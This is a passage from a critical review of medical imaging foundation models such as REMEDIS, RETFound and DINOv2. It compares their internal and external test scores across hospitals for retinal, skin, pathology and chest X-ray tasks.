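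The next table compares REMEDIS with the JFT network, the closer comparison because the two differ mainly in the medical round. Scores are AUROC except for skin conditions, where the score is the share of cases in which the right condition is among the network's top three predictions. The last two columns give REMEDIS's lead after converting the scores to logits.

| Task | Training source → external source | JFT network | REMEDIS | Internal lead (logit) | External lead (logit) |
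|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US → Australia and New Zealand | 0.923 → 0.755 | 0.926 → 0.763 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Diabetic macular edema | Thailand → Australia | 0.891 → 0.718 | 0.902 → 0.731 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Chest X-ray findings | Stanford → NIH | 0.816 → 0.785 | 0.833 → 0.798 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer patients → colorectal cancer patients in Graz | 0.916 → 0.791 | 0.954 → 0.876 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
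| Colorectal cancer survival | Graz, 1984–2007 → Graz, 2008–2013 | 0.699 → 0.664 | 0.748 → 0.712 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | UK → US | 0.869 → 0.711 | 0.870 → 0.725 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

In the lymph node test, REMEDIS's lead on the logit scale stayed about the same at the external site, which is what higher accuracy alone would produce if the true line has a slope near 1. Without the conversion, the result looks like a large gain in robustness, because the lead in AUROC more than doubled, from 3.8 points to 8.5.

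REMEDIS's lead over the JFT network was clearly larger in external tests than in internal ones only on mammograms, and that exception may be due to a misprint. The preprint's appendix gives the JFT network an internal score of 0.855 on mammograms instead of 0.869, which would raise REMEDIS's internal lead to 0.13. The appendix also gives the JFT network a lower internal score on macular edema, 0.883. REMEDIS's lead over the ImageNet network was larger externally on two tasks, macular edema and survival, and smaller on four.

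REMEDIS therefore resembles result A in the earlier invented example. Training on medical images made the networks more accurate, and the advantage carried over to the new site. Two or three networks per task are too few to fit a reliable line, but these scores give little reason to think REMEDIS adds robustness beyond what its higher accuracy explains.

In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) built RETFound with a similar sequence of training on photographs and then medical images. RETFound consists of two models, one for fundus photographs and one for optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Both rounds of training used masked autoencoding, which hid 75% of each fundus photograph and 85% of each OCT scan in the second round. That round used 904,170 fundus photographs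 and 736,442 OCT scans. Moorfields supplied 90.2% of the fundus photographs and 85.2% of the scans, from 37,401 patients with diabetes, and the rest came from public collections.

The team compared RETFound with three other pretrained models:

- SL-ImageNet learned to label about 14 million everyday photographs.
- SSL-ImageNet learned by self-supervision from about 1.4 million everyday photographs. RETFound started from this model's weights.
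- SSL-Retinal learned by self-supervision from retinal images, starting from random weights.

All four models were the same large vision transformer, and the researchers fine-tuned them in the same way, so this compares pretraining methods more cleanly than a study of different network designs would. Comparing RETFound with SSL-ImageNet tests what further pretraining on retinal images adds, and comparing it with SSL-Retinal tests whether starting with ImageNet photographs helps. The comparison with SL-ImageNet is harder to interpret because the two models differ in their pretraining images, the number of images and the training method.

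For the external test, the researchers used three public collections of fundus photographs: APTOS-2019 and IDRiD from India, and MESSIDOR-2 from France. Each model graded diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-stage scale. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one collection, tested it on the other two, and averaged AUROC over the five stages. RETFound scored highest in all six pairings of training and test collection.

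RETFound still performed much worse on collections it wasn't fine-tuned on. After fine-tuning on APTOS-2019, it scored 0.943 on held-out APTOS-2019 images, 0.822 on IDRiD and 0.738 on MESSIDOR-2. Some of this drop may come from differences in grading, since three retina specialists agreed on the MESSIDOR-2 grades, while a single clinician may have graded APTOS-2019. Comparing two versions of RETFound on MESSIDOR-2 avoids much of this problem. The version fine-tuned on MESSIDOR-2 scored 0.884 there, 0.146 more than the version fine-tuned on APTOS-2019.

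The same check is not possible for IDRiD. The paper reports the same value, 0.822, and the same confidence interval for RETFound fine-tuned on IDRiD and RETFound fine-tuned on APTOS-2019, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

RETFound also led on most internal tests, so its external lead alone does not show added robustness. One result even points the other way. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Moorfields patients to predict who would have a stroke or another serious illness within three years, then tested them on UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. For ischaemic stroke, RETFound was significantly better than SSL-Retinal at Moorfields, but the two were about equal on UK Biobank. RETFound's AUROC with fundus photographs fell by 0.16, from 0.754 to about 0.59, and it fell by 0.19 with OCT scans. (Moorfields had also supplied most of the pretraining images, which may have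 flattered the internal score.)

A change in the age mix between Moorfields and UK Biobank could lower a model's score on illness prediction even if the model analyzed the retina equally well. In a separate test on heart attacks, Zhou and colleagues compared patients with control groups of different ages. When the average difference was 5.3 years, a formula that used only age reached an AUROC of 0.63 and beat both ImageNet models. They acknowledge a "significant fall in performance" on new groups of patients and attribute it to differences in age, ethnicity and imaging devices.

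Summaries tend to omit this qualification. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* (Chia, Antaki and colleagues, 2024), a review from the RETFound group, lists better external performance without retraining among RETFound's advantages. That is true of most of the comparisons, but the review does not mention how much performance dropped in external tests.

### Labels from the new hospital

The main claim for REMEDIS was that it reduces the number of labelled images needed from a new site. Azizi and colleagues took networks already trained on the task at the first site and retrained them on growing shares of the labelled images from the external site. They then calculated how many of those images REMEDIS needed to match the best score the JFT network reached with access to all of them.

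| Task | Share of external training labels REMEDIS needed |
|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 33.2% |
| Diabetic macular edema | 7.2% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 16.8% |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 5.7% |
| Colorectal cancer survival | 14.1% |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 8.7% |

For macular edema, 7.2% is about 180 of the 2,524 Australian training images. The 93% reduction in labels that Chia and colleagues cite comes from this percentage.

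These savings range from 3-fold to about 18-fold. Google Research's summary of the work, *Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision*, mentions the JFT network and then gives a range of 3 to 100 times. The top of that range seems to come from comparisons with the weaker ImageNet network. REMEDIS matched that network's best mammography score with 1.4% of the US labels (confidence interval 0% to 4.9%), a 71-fold saving.

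A real hospital would probably save less labelling, because the researchers used more labels than they counted. They chose the retraining settings, such as the learning rate, by training on all the external training images and checking the results on a separate set of external images. For macular edema, that separate set had 643 labelled images, more than three times the roughly 180 that REMEDIS needed for training, so a hospital with only 180 labelled images could not choose its settings this way. However, Azizi and colleagues point out that tuning the settings for each smaller share of the training images might have produced better scores than they reported.

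The retraining results also show that local labels helped more than better pretraining on the Australian and New Zealand skin photographs. The weaker ImageNet network scored 0.816 after retraining on a tenth of the local labels, while REMEDIS scored 0.763 without any. That tenth was still about 1,700 cases, so labeling them took substantial work.

REMEDIS often gained more from local labels too. On the Australian macular edema images, its lead over the JFT network grew from 0.013 before retraining to 0.061 after both had used all the labels. This is better evidence for pretraining than the external scores without retraining, but it suggests only that a hospital that can label some images may need fewer of them with a well-pretrained model, not that the model will be reliable without retraining.

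### Who chose the test sites

The developers chose the external sites in all three studies, which leaves open whether the same training method would perform best at hospitals that someone else picked.

The second Google study is also only partly independent of the first. Three of its six tasks reuse the first study's pairs of data sources: CheXpert and the NIH for chest X-rays, the UK and Chicago for mammograms, and a US service and Australasian clinics for skin images. REMEDIS starts from the same family of pretrained networks. If something about the NIH images suits those networks, it would appear as better generalisation in both studies.

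Not every external test involved a new hospital. For colorectal cancer survival, both sets of slides came from the Medical University of Graz, and the external set came from more recent patients. This is a useful test of change over time, but it cannot show how well a model would perform on slides stained by another laboratory. The lymph node test was harder than an ordinary move between hospitals because the type of cancer changed as well as the hospital.

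The confidence intervals also make the scores look more certain than they are. In the REMEDIS and RETFound studies, they come from training the same model several times and testing each copy on the same patients, so they measure how much the score varies between training runs, not how much it would vary with different patients. On the survival task, REMEDIS has an external interval of 0.710 to 0.714, although the test had only 168 patients. An interval that accounted for the choice of patients would be roughly 0.15 wide or more.

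The p-values share this limitation. Zhou and colleagues report that RETFound beat the next-best model with p below 0.001. This means RETFound would probably still lead if they retrained both models and tested them on the same images, but it might not at another hospital.

Outsiders can check the RETFound results more easily than Google's. JFT-300M is private, and so are most of the labelled datasets REMEDIS used for tasks other than chest X-rays. Zhou and colleagues released RETFound's weights and ran their diabetic retinopathy tests on public images, so other groups could repeat those tests and compare RETFound with different models.

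## Independent comparisons on retinal images

Other groups have since compared RETFound with networks that its developers left out of their own comparisons. The main one is DINOv2, a general encoder that Meta trained on 142 million everyday photographs. If pretraining on retinal images makes a model robust, RETFound should lose less accuracy than DINOv2 on images from new places.

The most detailed comparison is *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It is only partly independent, because two of RETFound's developers, Yukun Zhou and Pearse Keane, are joint first and joint last authors, respectively. Many of its results were unfavorable to RETFound, though, so bias toward the model is not an obvious problem.

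### Eye disease

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned RETFound and three sizes of DINOv2, following the original RETFound study's procedure and data splits. DINOv2-Large and RETFound each have 303 million weights.

On internal tests of diabetic retinopathy grading, DINOv2-Large beat RETFound on all three public collections, scoring 0.952 against 0.944 on APTOS-2019, 0.906 against 0.883 on MESSIDOR-2, and 0.850 against 0.823 on IDRiD. The external results were mixed. The table also includes results for sorting glaucoma into three stages on one collection from South Korea (Glaucoma Fundus) and one from Spain (PAPILA). Kappa measures how often a model's chosen grade matches the label, adjusted for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

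| Fine-tuned on → tested on | AUROC, DINOv2-Large | AUROC, RETFound | Kappa, DINOv2-Large | Kappa, RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS-2019 → IDRiD | 0.815 | 0.799 | 0.306 | 0.218 |
| APTOS-2019 → MESSIDOR-2 | 0.817 | 0.725 | 0.362 | 0.267 |
| IDRiD → APTOS-2019 | 0.783 | 0.752 | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| IDRiD → MESSIDOR-2 | 0.792 | 0.804 | 0.302 | 0.267 |
| MESSIDOR-2 → APTOS-2019 | 0.750 | 0.807 | 0.232 | 0.399 |
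| MESSIDOR-2 → IDRiD | 0.748 | 0.769 | 0.135 | 0.157 |
| Glaucoma Fundus → PAPILA | 0.625 | 0.558 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| PAPILA → Glaucoma Fundus | 0.634 | 0.686 | 0.241 | 0.017 |

Each model has the higher AUROC in four of the eight pairs. The better model can change when the same two collections swap training and test roles. DINOv2-Large led by 0.092 when the models were trained on APTOS-2019 and tested on MESSIDOR-2, and RETFound led by 0.057 in the reverse direction. Either model could therefore have appeared clearly better in a study that ran only one of these tests.

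DINOv2-Large's average lead over RETFound was 0.008 across the six retinopathy pairs, compared with 0.019 on the internal tests. On the logit scale, the average lead fell from 0.20 to 0.05, so most of DINOv2-Large's advantage on familiar images did not carry over to new ones. This weakly suggests that RETFound is more robust relative to its internal accuracy. The evidence is weak because the lead in individual pairs ranged from 0.53 in DINOv2-Large's favour to 0.33 in RETFound's.

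Model size did not predict external performance either. DINOv2-Small, with 22 million weights, had the best AUROC of the four models in two pairs, IDRiD to APTOS-2019 (0.808) and PAPILA to Glaucoma Fundus (0.689).

DINOv2-Large has the higher kappa in six of the eight pairs, but in two of them RETFound has the higher AUROC. The larger disagreement is in the last row of the table, where RETFound ranked patients better but had a kappa of 0.017. Its accuracy there was 50.8%, and 51% of the Korean test images show no glaucoma, so RETFound seems to have classified almost every eye as healthy. A new threshold chosen on Korean patients might have fixed this, but without one the model would have been useless despite its better AUROC. In the transfer from Korea to Spain, both models' kappas were close to zero.

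The new scores also suggest that the external score was the wrong one in the original RETFound paper's duplicated IDRiD result. Hou and colleagues obtained 0.823 after fine-tuning on IDRiD and 0.799 after fine-tuning on APTOS-2019.

### Heart disease and stroke

RETFound predicted illness outside the eye better than DINOv2 did. Hou and colleagues reran the original study's three-year predictions for heart failure, heart attack and ischaemic stroke, again fine-tuning on Moorfields patients and testing on UK Biobank. The table gives AUROC, and each column uses the best of the three DINOv2 models. The last two columns are estimates of the AUROC from age alone.

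| Illness | RETFound, Moorfields | Best DINOv2, Moorfields | RETFound, UK Biobank | Best DINOv2, UK Biobank | Age alone, Moorfields | Age alone, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.674 | 0.623 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Heart attack | 0.732 | 0.711 | 0.594 | 0.559 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.586 | 0.590 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

RETFound led on heart failure, heart attack and stroke at Moorfields. In UK Biobank, its lead on heart failure and heart attack was larger than at Moorfields, as would be expected of a more robust model. According to the paper's text, it also led on stroke in UK Biobank, but in the supplementary scores it tied with DINOv2-Large.

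The age estimates make that result less impressive. In every group, the people who became ill were older on average than the controls. If ages in both groups roughly follow a normal curve, ranking people by age alone gives

AUROC = Φ( (mean age of cases − mean age of controls) / √(SD² of cases + SD² of controls) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and SD is the standard deviation of age. For heart failure in UK Biobank, the means were 61.9 and 57.1 years and the standard deviations 6.2 and 7.9. The fraction is 0.48, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. The formula is approximate, but for heart attacks at Moorfields it gives 0.62, close to the 0.63 that the RETFound team measured for age in a comparison with the same age gap.

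By this estimate, age alone would have matched or beaten every network in UK Biobank. At Moorfields, RETFound beat age by 0.06 to 0.11, so it also used other information there. That information did not help enough in UK Biobank for RETFound to outperform age.

The networks' yes-or-no predictions were no more useful. Half the people in each UK Biobank test became ill, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. All the networks scored between 49% and 52%. On heart failure, DINOv2-Large labelled almost nobody as ill, and RETFound did only slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.11.

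The study's p-values overstate how certain the differences are. Hou and colleagues drew 100 random samples, each a fifth of the test set, and ran a t-test on the 100 scores as if they were independent observations. Drawing more samples from the same patients would make almost any difference significant. The heart failure test in UK Biobank had 248 cases and 248 controls, so RETFound's lead of 0.05 is plausible but not certain.

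### Why the two kinds of task might differ

Hou and colleagues attribute the split to pretraining. DINOv2 was trained on far more images, which could help it recognise visible damage such as bleeding in the retina. RETFound was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of retinal images, which could have helped it learn the fine detail of blood vessels, where signs of heart disease may appear. The experiment cannot test this explanation because the two models differ in the type and number of pretraining images and in the training method.

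Other comparisons hold the pretraining method fixed. In the original RETFound study, adding retinal images to a masked autoencoder pretrained on photographs improved external retinopathy grading in all six pairings. The RETFound team's later paper, *Generalist versus specialist vision foundation models for ocular disease and oculomics* (2025), compared DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with RETFound-DINOv2, which was trained on retinal images using DINOv2's method. It reported that the retinal version did better on both eye disease and systemic illness.

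If that result holds up, pretraining on retinal images helps with both kinds of task, and the original RETFound did worse than DINOv2 on eye disease because of its training method or because it was trained on fewer images. The result comes from the model's own developers, so other groups need to repeat it.

RETFound also had an advantage in predicting systemic illness because the data were similar to its pretraining data. Moorfields supplied most of the pretraining images and all the patients for fine-tuning. The external test used UK Biobank images, which were also fairly similar because they came from an earlier model in the same line of Topcon cameras. The retinopathy and glaucoma collections, by contrast, came from India, France, Spain and South Korea.

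Another possible explanation is that RETFound estimates age from the retina more accurately than the other models. This would help it predict all three illnesses, at Moorfields and in UK Biobank, without detecting any sign of heart disease. Testing the models on cases and controls of the same age would show how much of RETFound's lead is due to age. A shortage of labels is an unlikely explanation, since RETFound kept its lead at Moorfields whether the researchers used 10% or all of the training data.

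In *FusionFM*, Zou, Goh and colleagues (2025) compared four retinal encoders, but not DINOv2, on predicting systemic illness. They froze the encoders, trained classifiers for diabetes and high blood pressure on a population study in Singapore, and tested them on UK Biobank. On UK Biobank, the four encoders had similar AUROCs for diabetes, and high blood pressure remained difficult to predict with any of them. Retinal pretraining alone does not seem to make these predictions transfer well to another population.

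### Frozen encoders on ten collections

A much broader benchmark appears to show retinal pretraining losing badly. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, evaluated 22 models on ten public collections of fundus photographs:

- BRSET and mBRSET, from Brazil
- IDRiD, RFMiD and RFMiD 2.0, from India
- REFUGE and JSIEC1000, from China
- Messidor-2, from France
- PAPILA, from Spain
- G1020, from Germany

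The tasks were to detect any diabetic retinopathy, retinopathy serious enough for referral, and optic nerve damage from glaucoma. Not every collection has labels for every task, so there are 19 combinations of collection and task. Ten vision-only encoders, six image-text models used in two ways, and six multimodal language models were tested on all 19, giving 532 evaluations.

Restrepo and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.828 for general vision-only encoders and 0.667 for those pretrained on eye images. They describe general encoders as a strong and robust baseline for retinal work.

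These scores measure how useful an encoder's features are when local labels are available. For each collection, the researchers froze the encoder, trained a linear probe on that collection's training images, and tested the probe on held-out images from the same collection. No probe was tested on a different collection, so the scores do not measure robustness at a new hospital.

The average for eye encoders also depends heavily on which models it includes. Six of the seven are versions of RETFound, one of them trained on OCT scans instead of fundus photographs. Both versions of RETFound-DINOv2 scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on all ten collections. The two versions' calibration errors also matched on every collection, as they would if the probes gave every image the same score.

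It seems more likely that the benchmark loaded the models or fitted the probes incorrectly than that both encoders are useless, because a RETFound-DINOv2 model did well after fine-tuning in another group's study. Without these two encoders, the eye encoders' average rises to about 0.73.

The next table shows each encoder's average linear-probe score over the 19 combinations and includes the image-text models. The averages come from rounded scores for each collection, so the last digit may be slightly off.

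| Encoder | Pretraining images | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | Medical images with text | 0.91 |
| RET-CLIP | Retinal images with reports | 0.88 |
| FLAIR | Retinal images with text | 0.87 |
| VisionFM | Eye images | 0.86 |
| DINOv2-Large | General | 0.84 |
| DINOv3-Large | General | 0.83 |
| ViT-Large | General | 0.81 |
| CLIP | General, with text | 0.80 |
| SigLIP2 | General, with text | 0.78 |
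| RETFound, four masked-autoencoder versions | Retinal images | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| EyeCLIP | Eye images with text | 0.57 |
| RETFound-DINOv2, two versions | Retinal images | 0.50 |

The four best encoders all learned from medical or eye images. The benchmark's summary hides this because it counts MedSigLIP as a general model and because RETFound supplies most of the eye encoders. What the table does show is that the original RETFound's frozen features worked poorly in this set-up. (Public collections like these may also have been in some of the medical models' pretraining data, which would flatter their scores.)

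RETFound's low scores may partly reflect how the researchers probed its features. The probes used a single summary embedding for each image. DINOv2's training works directly on that embedding, whereas RETFound's masked autoencoding scores only the reconstructed squares, so its summary may carry less information. The researchers also used the same regularisation setting for every encoder and did not rescale the features. They acknowledge that other choices could change the scores.

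Zou and colleagues also froze their encoders but found that RETFound generally did better than VisionFM, the opposite of the result in FOCUS. Since both studies used frozen encoders, other details of the set-up probably have a large effect on how the two models rank.

#### Mobile-phone photographs

Restrepo and colleagues emphasise the gap on mBRSET, the only collection taken with mobile phones. General encoders averaged 0.754 there and eye encoders 0.592, a difference of 0.162. The researchers suggest that current eye encoders may cope less well with devices other than desktop cameras, but warn that mBRSET also differs in its patients and labels.

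The two failed encoders do not seem to be responsible, because these averages must leave them out. Eye encoders average 0.918 on RFMiD 2.0 in the same set, which would be impossible if two of the seven had scored 0.50.

Still, the phone camera can explain only a small part of the difference. The gap was 0.122 on BRSET, the Brazilian collection from desktop cameras, and 0.133 on IDRiD. It was larger on REFUGE, a glaucoma collection from desktop cameras, where the four working versions of RETFound scored 0.38 to 0.60 and the general encoders scored 0.83 to 0.91. But on RFMiD 2.0, the eye encoders were ahead by 0.072. VisionFM, an eye encoder, scored 0.79 on the phone images, about the same as DINOv3 and slightly better than DINOv2.

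### Language models and adapters

The benchmark's tests of multimodal language models are closer to the situation of a hospital without local labels. Each model receives a photograph and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the eye shows diabetic retinopathy. Restrepo and colleagues scored each photograph by the model's probability of answering "yes".

Three versions of Google's medical model MedGemma averaged 0.803, compared with 0.658 for three general models. For detecting any retinopathy, the medical models reached 0.868, the same as general encoders with locally trained probes. Medical training mattered more than size. MedGemma with 27 billion weights scored 0.777, compared with 0.648 for the general Gemma 3 of the same size, and it was no better than MedGemma with 4 billion.

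The models' results varied widely between collections. MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.93 on Messidor-2, 0.73 on the Brazilian phone images, 0.62 on RFMiD and 0.48 on G1020. Glaucoma was especially difficult, and the medical models averaged 0.656 on it. The collections define glaucoma differently, and the two Brazilian ones record only whether the optic cup is enlarged, so inconsistent labels probably account for some of the errors.

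The zero-shot performance of image-text models also depended on how the disease description was worded. Using "a retinal image showing signs of" a disease instead of "a fundus photograph" showing it raised FLAIR's average from 0.720 to 0.822 but lowered MedSigLIP's from 0.582 to 0.406. A hospital with no labelled images could not tell which wording to use.

One part of FOCUS tests whether training on one collection helps on others. The researchers fine-tuned the six language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. They trained 36 adapters, each for one task on BRSET or mBRSET, and compared each tuned model with its untuned version.

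| Test | Change in AUROC | Change in accuracy | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection (36 tests) | +0.004 | +0.033 | −0.040 |
| Other collections (192 tests) | +0.002 | +0.012 | −0.018 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed AUROC, which measures how well the models ranked patients. It mostly improved their yes-or-no answers and the calibration of their probabilities, and a little under half of that improvement carried over to other collections. Calibration matters to a clinic, so the small change in AUROC understates the benefit.

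The result may also depend on how the adapters were trained. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained one adapter jointly on all three BRSET tasks. With their standard settings, Gemma 3's AUROC rose by 0.089 on BRSET and 0.021 on other collections, while the largest MedGemma's rose by 0.021 on BRSET and 0.033 on other collections. With other settings, Gemma 3's change on other collections ranged from −0.007 to +0.062. The near-zero average for those 36 adapters therefore doesn't show that local fine-tuning can't improve ranking elsewhere.

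### Small networks and training from scratch

Every network in the comparisons above was pretrained. In *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models for several retinal imaging classification tasks*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2026) trained four network designs from both pretrained and random weights. They also fine-tuned two DINOv2 models and three versions of RETFound. An earlier version of the study, *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), gives more of the individual scores.

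Pretrained networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch on all four tasks, by an average of 5 percentage points on OCT scans and 9 to 18 points on fundus photographs. These averages compare eight or nine pretrained networks with only four trained from scratch, but pretraining also helped when the two networks had the same design. For grading diabetic macular edema, it raised the accuracy of SwinV2-tiny, a compact transformer, from 79.0% to 99.2%. ConvNeXtV2-tiny, a compact convolutional network, gained only 4 points on the same task. The researchers made almost no random alterations to the training images, which probably hurt the networks trained from scratch more than the pretrained ones.

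Large-scale retinal pretraining added much less. Networks with fewer than 30 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet, matched or beat the 303-million-weight RETFound models on three of the four tasks:

- On OCT scans, the best compact network had an accuracy of 97.96% and the best RETFound model 97.29%.
- On macular edema, the scores were 99.24% and 99.06%, a difference of about one image.
- On glaucoma, the text puts SwinV2-tiny first with 93.19%, although one of the paper's own tables ranks RETFound-DINOv2 above it.
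- On diabetic retinopathy grading, RETFound-DINOv2 won with 71.15%, against 69.61% for SwinV2-tiny. SwinV2-tiny had a marginally higher F1 score.

Isztl and colleagues did no external testing and report each network's best validation accuracy from a single training run. Their study is good evidence that some pretraining helps when the new images resemble the training images. It does not show whether the small networks would perform as well as RETFound at another hospital.

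### A screening programme in Shanghai

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, compared RETFound with two small, older convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained all three on public images to detect diabetic retinopathy, then tested them on images from a new place, photographs from community screening in Shanghai. General practitioners and nurses often take such photographs without dilating the pupil, so the image quality is worse than in an eye clinic.

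| Network | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | Shanghai sensitivity | Shanghai specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 96.2% | 83.2% | 82.8% | 78.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 68.0% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 85.9% | 61.7% | 91.6% |

This comparison is one of the more informative ones because the three networks performed almost equally well internally. Each had a Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) between 0.78 and 0.79. In Shanghai the index fell to 0.61 for RETFound, 0.53 for ResNet-50 and 0.51 for EfficientNet-B3. Higher overall accuracy cannot explain RETFound's advantage in Shanghai, so this looks like a real gain in robustness, as in result B of the earlier invented example.

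However, part of the difference may come from thresholds. ResNet-50 missed more disease in Shanghai than it had before, but it also raised fewer false alarms. RETFound detected 71 more of the 337 diseased eyes than ResNet-50 did, but wrongly flagged 146 more of the 1,115 healthy ones. The networks also differ in design and size, so retinal pretraining may not be what made RETFound more robust.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned RETFound on images from the Shanghai programme and compared it with two commercial products. The tuned model detected retinopathy with a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 78.9% and 77.7% for the better product. Most of this advantage seems to come from the local training, although the group presents it as a benefit of RETFound. The test images are probably the same as in the first experiment, since the numbers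 of diseased and healthy eyes match, and RETFound without Shanghai training was only a few points better than that product on them.

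## Chest X-ray encoders tested across hospitals

Chest X-rays are well suited to testing encoders across hospitals, because several institutions have released large public collections. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, count 112,120 images in the NIH's ChestX-ray14, 224,316 in Stanford's CheXpert, 377,110 in MIMIC-CXR from Boston and more than 160,000 in PadChest from Spain. Researchers can train a classifier on labels from one collection and test it on another. But developers also pretrain their encoders on these collections, which leaves few large public ones that a modern encoder hasn't been trained on.

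### Supervised classifiers at a second hospital

Ordinary supervised classifiers sometimes do well at a second hospital, which leaves less for large-scale pretraining to improve. Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, took eight classifiers that different teams had trained on CheXpert for a competition and ran them on 420 NIH X-rays without retraining. They scored yes-or-no predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

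MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The table compares the average of the eight classifiers with radiologists who read the same images.

| Finding | Classifiers, CheXpert | Radiologists, CheXpert | Classifiers, NIH | Radiologists, NIH |
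|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.621 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| Edema | 0.550 | 0.507 | 0.662 | 0.618 |
| Atelectasis | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.551 | 0.455 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.517 | 0.492 |
| Average | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.537 |

None of the eight classifiers did significantly worse than the radiologists on the NIH images, and five did significantly better on average. The radiologists' scores also give some idea of how hard each set of images was. For cardiomegaly, the classifiers' MCC fell by 0.126 from the Stanford images to the NIH images, and the radiologists' fell by 0.074, so harder images or different labels may explain more than half of the classifiers' drop.

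The comparison is limited because different radiologists read the two sets, and the NIH sample deliberately included at least 50 cases of each finding. MCC depends on how common a finding is, so the scores might differ in an ordinary clinic.

The same eight classifiers all did worse, by 0.036 MCC on average, when tested on phone photos that a physician took of CheXpert X-rays on a computer monitor. The patients and labels had not changed. For these classifiers, the change in image quality alone reduced measured performance more than the move to the NIH did.

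Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that larger and better datasets explain why their result is more favourable than the one in the older pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. A simpler explanation may be that the CheXpert classifiers had trained at only one hospital, so they had no difference between hospitals to exploit. The networks in the Zech study did badly mainly when they had trained at two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia.

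### The same network with different starting weights

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 train one network design on the same labels from different starting weights and test the resulting models on another collection of chest X-rays.

Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, compared two versions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. One was pretrained only on ImageNet. The other started from the same ImageNet weights and then had 20 rounds of contrastive pretraining on unlabelled X-rays from the NIH and CheXpert. They froze both encoders, trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH labels, and tested it on X-rays from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia competition. The average AUROC over three training runs was 0.674 with the ImageNet encoder and 0.780 with the X-ray encoder.

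This gain is large, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital, because the RSNA competition took its images from the NIH collection. The researchers also held out each of the three sources in turn and reported a gain of about 0.095 from X-ray pretraining. Only CheXpert comes from a different hospital than the other two, and its test set had 8 pneumonia cases among 202 images.

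The internal score is also surprisingly low. On NIH validation images, the classifier built on the X-ray encoder reached only 0.622, well below its score on the RSNA images. It was trained on 240 pneumonia cases, and the validation set had only 27, so the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.11 either side. Differences in labelling may also have made the RSNA test easier. The internal score is too uncertain to show whether the external gain reflects robustness or just a better classifier.

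In the second part of the study, Bouaziz and Chebouba trained a separate linear classifier on each encoder's features to tell NIH images from CheXpert images. It was right 98.9% of the time with the X-ray encoder and almost always right with the ImageNet encoder. Pretraining on X-rays therefore improved transfer without removing the information that identifies an image's source. This was possible because all the pneumonia labels came from the NIH, so the pneumonia classifier could not learn that one source had more pneumonia than another.

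The researchers then tried to remove the signature. During pretraining, they attached a classifier that predicted the source of each image, and reversed its training signal before it reached the encoder, which pushes the encoder towards features that make the source harder to predict. Accuracy at identifying the source fell from 98.9% to 85.0%, still far above the 50% expected by chance. Average AUROC on the RSNA images fell to 0.724, and its standard deviation over the three runs rose from 0.020 to 0.096. On CheXpert, AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but that result comes from the same 8 cases. The researchers had chosen the strength of the reversed signal partly by AUROC on images from the target source, which should have helped this version.

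In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) tested a clearer change of hospital. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on NIH labels for seven findings and tested them on CheXpert, without using CheXpert labels for training or choosing settings. One encoder had ImageNet weights, and the other was pretrained on chest X-rays with BYOL, a self-distillation method. With a linear probe, AUROC was 0.82 for ImageNet and 0.87 for BYOL. Training the network's last block as well raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.88.

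BYOL's lead shrank from 5 points to 3 with this partial fine-tuning, so the NIH labels seem to have supplied some of what the ImageNet encoder lacked. All four scores are point estimates. Bouaziz and colleagues no longer have the records of individual runs and did not test for significance.

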